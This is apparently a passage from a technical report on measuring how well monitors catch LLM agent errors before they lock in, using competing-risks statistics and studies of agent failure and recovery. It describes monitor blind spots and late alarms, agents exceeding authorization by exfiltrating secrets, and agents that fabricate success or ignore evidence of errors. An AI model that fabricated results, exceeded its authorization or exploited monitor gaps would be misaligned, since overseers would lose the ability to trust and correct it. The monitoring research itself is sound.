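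Checks on the same run are rarely independent. A detector that flags an unusual but harmless plan may flag it at every step, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. The share of good runs stopped can then be far below 64%, so measuring it directly is better than calculating it from the false-alarm rate per check.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, did so for agents that use websites. One of their monitors relies on simple patterns in the agent's behavior, such as repeated clicks and execution errors. It caught 19% of failed runs when it was allowed to wrongly stop 5% of successful ones, and 43% when that limit was raised to 20%. A catch counted only if it came at or after the decisive error and before the run ended. Pan and colleagues chose the best threshold for each limit on the same runs they used to measure performance, so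 the figures are probably a little optimistic.

Whether the larger budget is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails. The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs.

| Failed runs without a monitor | Budget for wrongly stopped runs | Failing runs stopped | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 95 | 25 |
| 500 | 20% | 215 | 100 |
| 100 | 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 100 | 20% | 43 | 180 |

For the more reliable agent, the monitor stops more good runs than failing ones at either budget. That may be acceptable if a stopped run can easily resume.

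CUSUM is slow to react to a single observation because it relies on accumulated evidence. The Shewhart chart uses only the latest observation. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart has the highest probability of catching a change at the moment it occurs. It may therefore suit errors that lock in at once, which made up 39% of the decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues timed.

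Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared a monitor that accumulates evidence with a memoryless one on 1,002 runs with injected failures. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when three or fewer steps remained after the failure began, 14 points higher when four to eight remained, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained. On two sets of short runs, the memoryless monitor distinguished failing runs from healthy ones better.

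Runs may rarely leave enough time for a monitor to accumulate evidence. Dubey also tried both monitors on 771 failed runs from another project. In the 7% of runs with at least nine steps left, the accumulating monitor detected 51% of failures and the memoryless one 17%. But in the 61% of runs that ended within three steps, neither monitor detected any failures.

### Choosing a detector

A detector can have high recall, meaning that it flags a large share of bad runs at some point, and still raise its alarms too late. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) tested several monitors on four sets of agent tasks. On three of the sets, two older methods flagged between 81% and 100% of the failed runs, but typically just before the run ended. The paper's own monitor flagged between 56% and 93% of failed runs across the four sets, and its warnings came earlier. However, the paper measured how early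 a warning came by counting back from the end of the run, so even an early warning may have come after the point of no return.

Alarms can also come too soon. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect coding agents that exceed their authorization, for example by copying secrets to an outside server. They counted an alarm as timely if it came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. A detector with 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those alarms were timely, about the same share as for alarms raised at random times. More than three quarters went off while the agent was still behaving properly.

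Multiplying recall by the timely share gives 20%, which is the detector's effective coverage if every fix window is three steps and the response is instant. Another detector, which judged the meaning of the agent's steps, had a timely share of 89%, so it would need a recall of only 22% to match that coverage. Language models generated these runs from templates, and the average run had fewer than 13 steps, so the percentages may not hold for longer runs.

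A fair comparison of two detectors could go as follows:

1. Decide what share of good runs the detectors may wrongly stop, and set both thresholds to meet it. Use good runs from the system in which the detectors will work. When Dubey moved a monitor to a different model without recalibrating it, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs.
2. Plant the same harmless errors for both detectors and record each detection time, counted from the error. Record "never" for the misses, and count any alarm before the error as false.
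3. Estimate the fix windows for the kinds of damage that matter, and the response time after each detector's alarms.
4. Calculate effective coverage for both detectors, using the individual fix windows if they are available.
5. Repeat the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible damage rates. If the same detector wins throughout, choose it. If the winner changes, consider running both.

The individual windows matter because choosing a detector by the mean window can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose half of the errors lock in after one step and half after 100. The fast detector saves 65% of the errors and the slow one 54%, even though the mean window, about 50 steps, is longer than the 37 steps at which the two detectors tie. The slow detector does worse because it finds very little in a one-step window and gains little from the extra time in a long one.

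### Running both detectors

When two detectors work independently on an error that either could find, their hazards add, so rates of 1 and 0.1 become 1.1. When only one detector can find the error, the rate is that detector's alone. Effective coverage is therefore the sum of the contributions from each group of errors. The table uses the two detectors from the opening example at a damage rate of 0.2, and assumes that whether one detector can find an error is independent of whether the other can.

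| Who can find the error | Share of all errors | Detection rate | Saved, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 79.2% | 1.1 | 67.0% |
| Only the slow one | 19.8% | 0.1 | 6.6% |
| Only the fast one | 0.8% | 1 | 0.7% |
| Neither | 0.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 74.3% |

The pair saves 74%, compared with 67% for the fast detector alone. The benefit is larger near the damage rate at which the two detectors tie. At a rate of 0.027, each detector saves 78% alone and the pair saves 94%, because the fast detector catches most errors early and the slow one has time to catch many of the rest.

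Weaker detectors often miss the same errors, which reduces the benefit of combining them. In Dubey's 1,002 runs, the accumulating monitor detected 64% of failures and the memoryless one 43%. If their misses had been unrelated, 20% of the failures would have escaped both monitors, but 30% did. Detectors that use different kinds of evidence may share fewer misses. Dubey found that a language model acting as a judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted material had entered the agent's working text. The behavioral monitor caught all the corrupted cases in the same set of runs. A test of a pair should therefore record which detector found each error, since separate totals don't show the overlap.

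Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly stop 10% of good runs will together stop 19% if their false alarms are independent. To keep the combined rate within 10%, each detector must be limited to about 5%, which makes it slower or less sensitive. The monitor that Pan and colleagues tested caught 29% of failed runs with a 10% false-alarm limit and 19% with a 5% limit. Two such monitors limited to 5% each would catch 34% if their catches were independent, which is more than one monitor would catch at 10%. If they caught the same runs, they would catch only 19%, and the single monitor would be better.

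## Estimating the model from recorded runs

The examples so far started from known rates of detection and damage, but a team that operates an agent has to estimate them from logs. In some runs the agent repaired its errors before they caused damage, in others it did not, and some logs end while an error is still unresolved. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) explains how medical researchers analyse data of this kind.

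### From logs to probabilities

For agents, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect runs, including successful ones, and find the step at which each error occurred.
2. For each error, record whether the completed repair or the point of no return came first, and how many steps after the error it came.
3. If the recording ended before either event, mark the error as *censored* at the last recorded step.
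4. For each step after the error, count the errors that are still open and under observation. Divide the repairs at that step by this number, and do the same with the lock-ins. The results are estimates of the two *cause-specific hazards*.
5. Multiply each hazard by the estimated probability that an error is still open when the step begins, and add up the products over all steps so far. The sum is the cumulative incidence, and this way of calculating it is the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*.

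The table applies this to 20 hypothetical errors. Six of the recordings end after the first step with the error still open.

| Step after the error | Open and observed | Repaired | Locked in | Recording ends | Probability of being open at the start | Adds to share repaired | Adds to share locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
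| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Total | | 6 | 8 | 6 | | 45% | 55% |

At step 2, the repair hazard is 1/4. Half of all errors are still open at that point, so the step adds 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5 percentage points, to the share repaired. The estimated effective coverage is 45%.

Dividing the six repairs by all 20 errors gives only 30%, because it counts every unfinished recording as a loss. Leaving out the unfinished recordings gives 6/14, or 43%, but ignores that the six errors in them were still open after the first step. The Aalen–Johansen estimator assumes that these six would have fared like the four errors that stayed under observation, so each of those four represents 12.5% of all errors instead of 5%. If the one repair at step 2 had been a lock-in, the estimate would have been 32.5% instead of 45%. When no recording ends early, the estimate is the number of repairs divided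 by the number of errors.

The label for an error that is still open at the end of a run depends on why the run ended. If the recording stopped because of a limit unrelated to the error, the error is censored, because nobody knows how it would have ended. If the agent hands in work that contains the error and a test then judges that work, the error is "locked in", because the task has reached its point of no return. Marking that error as censored would treat it as if it could still be repaired.

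Observation can also start late. If a monitor begins at step 10 of a run, an error from step 4 has already been open for six steps. Errors from step 4 that were repaired or locked in before step 10 are missing from the data. Putter and colleagues add a column for the entry time, so that each case counts as "at risk" only once its outcome could be recorded. Without that column, the six unobserved steps would count as time at risk, and the estimates of both hazards would be too low.

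### The Kaplan–Meier mistake

Survival software usually offers the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which was designed for a single kind of event. It multiplies the chances of avoiding the event at each step. Someone studying detection might mark every lock-in as censored and read the share of detected errors off the curve.

The hazard used to compute that curve is correct, because treating the competing event as censored gives the right cause-specific hazard, as Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) prove in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*. The mistake is to calculate a probability from this hazard without also using the hazard of the competing event.

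Suppose detection and damage have the same constant rate μ, every error is detectable, and the response is instant. After t steps, the two methods give

Kaplan–Meier: 1 − e^(−μt)

cumulative incidence: ½ × (1 − e^(−2μt))

At μ = 0.1, the Kaplan–Meier curve is at 63% after ten steps, while the share of errors caught in time is 43%. In the long run, the curve reaches 100%, although the system catches only 50% of errors in time. The curve is too high because the method treats errors that have locked in as if they were still as likely to be repaired as open ones.

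For the 20 errors in the table, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share repaired is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 70%. The same method gives 74% for the share locked in, so the two estimates add up to 144%. Putter and colleagues found the same problem in data on 329 men with HIV, in whom either AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus could appear first. The Kaplan–Meier estimates after 13 years were 56.7% and 49.6%, which add up to 106.3%. The correct estimates were 40.8% and 37.5%.

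The error is small when the competing event is rare. In *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues (2011) report on 84,843 hip replacements in Denmark, where a patient's death prevents a later failure of the implant. After five years, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of implant failure was 4.3% and the cumulative incidence was 4.1%. After ten years, when more patients had died, the two estimates were 8.5% and 7.2%.

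*An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) gives an example with more competing events. Of 156,245 patients with blood clots in their veins, nearly half died of non-cardiovascular causes during the study. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death was 30.7%, while the Aalen–Johansen estimate was 23.5%. The gap between the two estimates can be much larger for agents because many of their errors lock in within a step or two.

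The Kaplan–Meier curve can still estimate what a detector would find if damage never came first, but only if detection and damage times are independent. A team that plans to make all of its agent's actions reversible may want to know this. Ranstam and colleagues describe a similar case in hip replacement. A patient considering the operation may want to know how long the implant would last if they lived, while a health service planning surgeries needs the cumulative incidence, since patients who have died will not need surgery.

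### What the records cannot show

In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that records of which event came first, and when, can never confirm this independence, because some model with independent times fits any such records perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the times are independent, and collecting more records of the same kind does not help.

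A forecast for a faster detector depends on this assumption, but the share of errors caught first under present conditions doesn't. Suppose that in the records, open errors reach an outcome at a constant rate of 0.2 per unit of time, and repairs and lock-ins are equally common at every age, so effective coverage is 50%. The team wants to know what would happen if every detection took half as long. The table gives three explanations that would produce exactly the same records.

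| What happens to the errors | Coverage now | Coverage with detection times halved |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and damage are independent, each with a rate of 0.1 | 50% | 67% |
| The detector can never find the half that lock in | 50% | 50% |
| For the half that lock in, detection would take 1.5 times as long as damage | 50% | 100% |

A faster detector would prevent no losses under one of these explanations and every loss under another. In an example from Tsiatis with two causes of death, 37% of individuals would survive for ten units of time if only one of the causes existed, but an otherwise correct calculation that assumed the causes were independent would give 14%.

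Explanatory variables can help identify the model under some conditions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives such conditions for two families of models. An analyst who relies on these conditions must still assume that the variables affect the event times as the model describes.

*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable". That is fair when the competing event is death, but an agent's log can continue after lock-in. In the wrong-directory run, the log includes the error message at step 23 even though the task was lost at step 6. If a monitor only records its alarms and never intervenes, the log can contain both the detection time and the point of no return for the same error. Anyone can then check whether the two times are related. One can forecast the effect of a detector that is twice as fast by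 halving each recorded detection time and recounting how many come before lock-in.

This method has two weaknesses. Damage may create the evidence that leads to detection, for example when a program fails because the agent deleted a file. The recorded detection then comes sooner than it would have without the damage. The agent may also repair some errors itself, which hides when they would have locked in.

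If the faster detector already exists, the most reliable approach is to assign runs at random to the old detector or the new one and compare the cumulative incidence of repair.

The forecast also has to specify which quantity will change. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a comment on the work of Beyersmann and colleagues, recommends that researchers say whether they want the total effect of a treatment or its effect in a hypothetical world without the competing event. For a monitor, the total effect is the change in effective coverage while damage continues as before, and the effect without damage is the change in eventual detection. A monitor that finds the same errors faster improves effective coverage but not eventual detection.

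### Mixing conspicuous and silent errors

In the three-state chain, averaging over syntactic and semantic errors overstated coverage. The same mistake is easy to make with pooled records, even when detection and damage are independent. Suppose half of an agent's errors are conspicuous, with a detection rate of 1 per step, and half are silent, with a rate of 0.02. The damage rate is 0.2 for both, and responses are instant. Effective coverage is

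conspicuous errors: 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 83%

silent errors: 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.2) = 9%

all errors: (83% + 9%) / 2 = 46%

Using the average detection rate of 0.51 would give 0.51/0.71, or 72%. This is far too high, because after five steps more than 99% of the errors still open are silent, and the pooled detection hazard has fallen from 0.51 to about 0.03.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the correct coverage of 46% without any information about the two kinds of error. So does a single constant rate of about 0.17 per step, calculated by dividing all detections by the total number of steps that errors spent open. But the single rate is unreliable for forecasting. If all detection times were halved, it would predict a coverage of 63%, while the true figure would be 54%, because most silent errors would still lock in before they were detected.

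A detection hazard that falls with the age of the error can be a sign of such a mixture, but it may also be that the detector is worse at finding old errors. The remedy is to divide the errors into kinds, estimate the hazards for each kind, and then average the coverage. The division has to be based on something visible when the error occurs, such as whether the command printed an error message. If errors were classified as "silent" because nobody detected them, silent errors would have zero coverage by definition.

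### Which errors reach the data

The estimator can correct for recordings that end early, but not for errors missing from the data. This problem is clearest in a collection of failed runs. Suppose the true detection rate is 0.2 and the damage rate is 0.1, so damage would take ten steps on average. Among the errors where damage comes first, it takes only 3.3 steps on average, because errors with longer fix windows usually get repaired. Using 3.3 steps as the typical window would give a damage rate of 0.3 and an effective coverage of 40%, when the true coverage is 67%.

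This bias is easy to recognise because the data contain no repaired errors. The correction is to add the repaired errors and divide the number of lock-ins by the total time that all errors were open. In this example, 100 errors would be open for a total of about 333 steps and 33 would lock in, which gives the correct damage rate of 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how long recoveries took in successful runs. Combining these times with the fix windows from failed runs would supply much of the data needed for a competing-risks analysis. The combined data would still omit errors that an agent repaired earlier in a run that eventually failed.

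Detection times have the same problem. In the example, detection would take five steps on average if damage never occurred, but the detections that come before damage also take 3.3 steps on average. With constant hazards, the time to the first event has the same distribution whichever event comes first. A team that compared its average detection time with the average fix window in its failed runs would conclude that detection and damage were equally fast, although detection is twice as fast.

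An alarm log also overrepresents slow-acting errors. Suppose half of all errors have a damage rate of 1 and half have a rate of 0.05, while the detection rate is 0.2 for both. The detector catches 17% of the fast-acting errors and 80% of the slow-acting ones before they cause damage. Slow-acting errors therefore make up 83% of the errors caught in time, and a team that studied only these cases would overestimate how long it has to catch an error. Auditing a random sample of runs, whether or not they raised an alarm, should reveal the missing errors.

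A monitor that records without intervening reduces this bias, because it can keep looking for an error after the damage. Zhao and colleagues tested such a monitor on 600 recorded runs, half of them successful. They cut each run at only a few points. If a monitor misses the error at one cut and recognises it at the next, the detection time is known only to lie between the two, which statisticians call *interval censoring*. Recorded runs can't show how the agent would have responded to an alarm, so the response time needs a separate test.

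If a run ends without a detection, we can't tell whether the detection would have come later or never. Arlat and colleagues faced this problem in their hardware experiments. Suppose a monitor would eventually find 80% of errors, at a rate of 0.1 per step for those it can find. A test with harmless errors that stops after ten steps would record detections for only 51% of them, with an average delay of 4.2 steps instead of the true ten. The test would therefore underestimate the share of errors the monitor can find and overestimate how quickly it finds them.

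A detection curve that is still rising when the test ends suggests that the test was too short, and the best remedy is to let some of the runs continue. Arlat and colleagues also considered setting the detection time of every undetected fault to the length of the experiment. Because the system never handles some faults, they could not say whether the resulting average would be too high or too low. They instead used the average of the observed times, which they knew was optimistic.

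The reason a run ended also matters. Putter and colleagues explain that a medical study overestimates the risk of disease if its healthiest participants drop out, and underestimates it if the sickest do. For agent runs, a fixed step limit is usually harmless, although errors late in a task get less follow-up and may be of a different kind. Runs that end because an error left the agent stuck and it gave up are a bigger problem, because marking that error as censored means assuming it had the same chance of repair as the others.

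Crashed runs need similar care. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or did not finish, mainly because of infrastructure problems. That was reasonable for a study of agent behaviour, but if an agent's own error crashes its environment, excluding the run removes a loss from the data.

A simple check is to calculate coverage twice, counting all censored errors first as lost and then as repaired. For the 20 errors in the table, this gives 30% and 60%, so the estimate of 45% depends heavily on the assumption about the missing outcomes.

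**Planting known errors.** A researcher can put errors into runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment. The time of each error is then known, and the data include errors that nobody would have noticed. The researcher can also let damage happen and see when the point of no return comes. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the earlier mixture, a test with equal numbers of conspicuous and silent errors gives a coverage of 46%, but coverage in use is 17% if only 10% of the agent's real errors are conspicuous.

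Arlat and colleagues recommend choosing both the faults and the system's workload at random, in proportion to how often they occur in operation. If that isn't practical, the researcher can measure coverage for each kind of error and weight the results by the real frequencies. Some planted errors will have no effect. In the hardware experiments, about 7% of the injected faults never became active, and Arlat and colleagues excluded them when calculating coverage. A false note that an agent never reads should be excluded for the same reason.

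**Several errors in one run.** Errors in the same run often have a common cause, so they provide less information than the same number of errors from separate runs. Ranstam and colleagues discuss this problem for patients with two artificial hips. Treating the hips as independent tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. For agents, a simple solution is to draw whole runs at random from the data, with replacement, redo the calculation on the drawn runs, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. If the data contain many runs of each task, drawing whole tasks is safer.

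### Estimating hazards with regression

The hand calculation gives one hazard for each step. An analyst can use regression to estimate how the hazards depend on the model, the task or the monitor. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did this for a single kind of event. Their test is based on the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose whether to wait or to take the smaller reward, which ended the run. They collected 84,540 runs with eight language models, and the agent took the smaller reward in about one in six of them.

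Their data had a row for every step of every run. The outcome was 1 at the step where the agent took the reward and 0 at every earlier step. If the agent waited until the end, all 20 rows had a 0, and the run counted as censored. They then fitted a logistic regression to these rows:

log(h / (1 − h)) = baseline for the step + effects of the conditions

Here h is the hazard of taking the reward at that step. Each step has its own baseline, so the hazard can take any shape over time. Telling an agent to act as a child, rather than as an adult, multiplied the odds of taking the reward at each step by 8.65.

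The shape of the hazard also differed between models. Some had a nearly constant hazard, some gave in mostly at the start, and others had an early and a late peak. Bogdanov and colleagues also drew Kaplan–Meier curves, which are appropriate here because the runs had no competing event.

Their analysis would need changes to fit the model of detection and damage. Their clock starts with the task, but it would have to start at an error. There would also have to be time between the error and the point of no return. In their test, taking the marshmallow is final, so nobody can correct it. A modified test could let the agent put the marshmallow back until an experimenter comes to collect it. Taking the marshmallow would then be the error, putting it back would be the repair, and the collection would be the point of no return.

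The third change is to give each row three possible outcomes: repair, lock-in or neither. A *multinomial* logistic regression handles this by estimating a separate equation for each event:

log(repair hazard / chance of neither) = repair baseline + effects on repair

log(lock-in hazard / chance of neither) = lock-in baseline + effects on lock-in

The calculation used in the table of 20 errors then converts the two estimated hazards into the cumulative incidence of repair for each model or monitor.

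Looking at only one of the two equations can be misleading, as two cancer trials discussed by Beyersmann and colleagues show. The new drugs slowed the disease, so patients stayed on treatment longer and had more time to experience side effects. The manufacturers reported a higher proportion of patients with side effects and interpreted this as a disadvantage. An analysis of the hazards found no statistically significant increase.

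The same thing can happen when a team makes an agent's actions easier to reverse. Effective coverage rises even if the detector is no faster, and someone who looks only at coverage could attribute the rise to the detector. Estimating the hazards separately would show that the improvement comes from slower damage.

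## What measurements of agents show

Most studies so far provide only part of the data needed to model detection and damage times. Some time the damage in failed runs, others count repairs, and they define errors differently. The command-line study by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to providing all the data, because it records when the error, the lock-in and the first visible sign occurred in the same runs.

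Zhao and colleagues took their tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks for agents that work in a terminal. They combined seven models with three scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to the command line. About 71% of the runs came from a public collection, and they produced the rest themselves. They removed incomplete runs and tasks that lacked runs from some model-scaffold combinations, which left 1,794 runs on 89 tasks. Of these runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

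### How quickly errors lock in

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were locked into failure by about step 12. Among the failed runs that ever showed a visible sign of failure, half had done so by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so a typical run continued for some time after failure was locked in.

The median error step and the median lock-in step are five steps apart, but the median fix window is only one step. Both figures can be right. For example, if three runs make their errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 21, the medians are 7 and 12, but two of the three windows last one step. A team that subtracted one median from the other would overestimate the typical fix window by a factor of five.

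Of the 1,184 decisive errors, 60.9% left at least one step for recovery, 43.9% left three or more, and 20.2% (239 errors) left more than ten. These shares are enough to estimate roughly how the damage hazard changes as an error gets older.

| Steps after the error | Still recoverable beforehand | Chance of lock-in at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the step of the error itself) | 100% | 39% |
| 1 | 61% | at least 18% |
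| 2 | at most 50% | at most 12% |
| 3 to 10 | 44% at step 3 | about 9% per step |

The last row assumes a constant hazard h over those eight steps. Of the errors with a window of at least three steps, 46% were still recoverable after step 10, so (1 − h)⁸ = 0.46 and h is about 9%. The rows for steps 1 and 2 use the median window, which is one step. At most half of the errors therefore had a window of two steps or more, so at least 10.9% of all errors locked in at step 1, or 18% of those still recoverable.

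The hazard therefore falls to about a quarter of its initial value within a few steps. A constant hazard of 39% would leave 0.4% of errors recoverable after ten steps, not 20%. Pooling fast-acting and slow-acting errors could produce this fall by itself.

Lock-in dates depend on the people who assign them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that in much of the data used to test failure detectors, the step labelled decisive is usually the last one in the run. The paper attributes this to how annotators wrote the labels rather than to how agents fail. Methods that relied on such regularities did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, which suggests that the true steps are not concentrated at the end. That fits the early lock-ins in the command-line study, although nobody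 has confirmed those by replay.

### What a monitor could have saved

Fix windows from failed runs overestimate the damage rate for errors in general, because they exclude errors that agents repaired. But they can be used to estimate what share of these failures an added monitor could have prevented. All of these runs failed without the monitor, so the agent's own repairs don't affect that estimate.

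Suppose a monitor looks once, one step after the error, and recognises 70% of errors. If its response is instant and always works, and if its chance of recognising an error has nothing to do with the length of the window, it prevents

0.70 × 60.9% = 43%

of the failures. Now suppose a perfect check comes ten steps after the error, which is about when visible signs typically appear. It can help only where the window lasted at least ten steps. With the hazard of 9% from the table, that is about 22% of the failures. The check that misses three errors in ten prevents about twice as many failures as the one that misses none.

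The next table adds two more detectors and shows what happens under each rule for ties.

| Added check | Errors it would eventually find | Failures prevented if a tie is in time | Failures prevented if a tie is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look after one step, finding 70% | 70% | 43% | 31–35% |
| One look after one step, finding everything | 100% | 61% | 44–50% |
| A look at every step from step 1, finding 10% of open errors each time | 100% | 26–33% | 22–30% |
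| One look after ten steps, finding everything | 100% | 22% | 20% |

The results are ranges because the published shares don't determine the exact number of two-step windows or the length of the longest ones. The early 70% check does better than the late perfect one under either rule. Even a perfect check after one step would miss at least 39% of the failures, because those errors locked in as they happened and only a check before the action could have prevented them.

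A slow response would remove much of the advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for failed attempts. If every repair took five steps while the damage continued, the 70% check would prevent only 23% of the failures. A monitor that can pause the agent avoids most of that loss.

Fast checks of roughly this kind exist for some errors. Dubey tested one that compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It caught 46% of the cases where Dubey had planted corrupted material in the agent's working text, and 215 of the 218 catches came within one step. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. With the fix windows above, a check like this would prevent about 28% of failures, more than the perfect check after ten steps. The 28% figure is only an illustration, since planted corruption may lock in at a different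 speed from the errors in the coding runs.

All of these percentages are probably somewhat low, because fix windows dated in hindsight understate the time a good monitor would have.

### A monitor tested on the same runs

Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor. They gave it 2,659 openings from 600 runs, and it judged from each opening whether the run had already locked in.

When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was correct 82% of the time. It detected 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given the task's core requirements. The requirements raised its recall from 15% to 32% for false premises, but only from 38% to 42% for problems in the environment. So for many errors, the monitor was limited mainly by a lack of information about what the agent was supposed to deliver, and a faster monitor with the same information would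 have had the same limitation.

The monitor's timing was much worse than its recall. It flagged only 3.7 to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. If it had recognised 28.8% of the errors one step after they occurred, it would have been in time for about 18% of the failures, about twice the best measured figure. This is the clearest measurement so far of the gap between what a detector finds and what it finds in time. Even 8.7% is an upper limit on effective coverage, because nobody tested whether an alarm would have led to a repair.

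The wording of the question may have delayed the monitor's alarms. The right answer to "has this run already locked in?" is no until lock-in happens, so an earlier alarm counted as a mistake. A monitor that looks for open errors might raise the alarm sooner.

Monitors that read whole transcripts get far higher recall, though partly by raising more false alarms. Rahman and colleagues gave finished Terminal-Bench runs to Claude Opus 4.6, which flagged 92% of the failed ones. Its precision was 84%, similar to the figure above, but three quarters of the runs in that test had failed. These figures imply that the model also flagged about half of the correct runs. The monitor that read only openings falsely flagged 2 to 3% of the early parts of successful runs, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference in recall.

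An alarm after lock-in could still prevent some wasted steps and warn the user not to trust the result. In 82% of the failed runs, the agent continued well past lock-in. In 24%, it kept repairing the wrong problem for a median of 21 further steps, and these runs account for 39% of all wasted steps. The agent fabricated a success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of the fabrications began at or after lock-in.

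### How often agents recover

In 71% of the successful runs, or about 433, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Another 1,184 runs contained a decisive error and failed. About 27% of all the runs with an error therefore ended in success.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar rate, with agents going on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. Both groups took many of their runs from the same public collection, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were separate. The 30.5% also leaves out 588 failed runs in which no single mistake stood out. Counting those as runs that never recovered lowers the rate to 20%.

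The average combines very different recovery rates. Agents recovered in 72% of the runs on software repositories but in only 19% of those on Terminal-Bench, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use. An equal mix of the two would have given 46%. They think the rates differ because a repository's tests expose the error and then confirm the repair, whereas many terminal tasks offer no such feedback. This is plausible, but they did not vary the feedback while keeping the task the same, and they describe their findings on recovery and detection as directional.

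In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. When agents did notice it, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

Mistakes also came in clusters. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of this clustering may come from pooling hard and easy tasks. Hard tasks produce more wrong steps, so in the pooled data wrong steps would tend to follow one another even if no mistake caused the next.

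*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked at smaller errors, such as typing a city into the wrong field. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. The rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, although the web runs also used a different model and scaffold.

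The median time for these recoveries was two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps. Agents therefore resolved roughly 27% of all desktop errors within two steps, and about as many again over the rest of the run. The hazard of self-recovery seems to fall as an error ages, much as the damage hazard does. In 172 cases the agent resolved the error without showing any sign of having recognised it.

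The agent completed the task in 60% of runs in which it resolved every marked error. It completed the task in 18% of runs in which it resolved only some of them, about the same as the 21% for runs in which it resolved none.

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, found 381 local errors in 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run. They set aside the one critical error in each run and followed the other 331. The agents later repaired 62% of these, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed in place but did no harm, such as a miscount that no later step used. These shares are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what happened to an error (kappa = 0.38).

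At the other extreme, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that agents rarely recovered from errors. Errors behaved as *absorbing* states, which a run enters and does not leave. The study covered 10,664 runs by nine models on synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but with sixteen links none succeeded more than a third of the time.

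Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but absorbing errors, from which a run never recovers, would produce the same decline even if the chance of a first error stayed constant, because more runs would already be wrong at later steps. This report does not use Mittal's projections for other benchmarks because the paper's formula, with a reliability of 0.61 per step, gives 2% success after eight steps, while the paper reports 42%.

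### Evidence that nobody used

An agent can fail to recover because nothing in the run reveals the error, or because it ignores the evidence. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in their 95 failed runs. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19, and never mentioned it in 41.

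A detector that read all of this evidence could therefore have found at most 72% of the errors from the record alone, and at most about a third of them immediately. In practice, something flagged a deviation in only 31% of the runs. A response followed in 34 runs. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it, as expected in a sample of failed runs.

At least 16 of the runs ended because the model provider's content filter blocked a call. The surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. These runs count as censored in the competing-risks model because they ended for an outside reason.

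Zhao and colleagues similarly attribute 58% of the decisive errors to information that was available but that the agent ignored, forgot or misread. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but they did so before lock-in in only 37% of the failed runs. This contrast probably overstates how inattentive the failing agents were, because they had a median of one step in which to respond and the first signal often came after that step.

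### Why the recovery rates differ

| Study | Runs | Errors counted | What counts as recovery | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Successful and failed | At least one per run | The task succeeds | About 27% of runs with an error |
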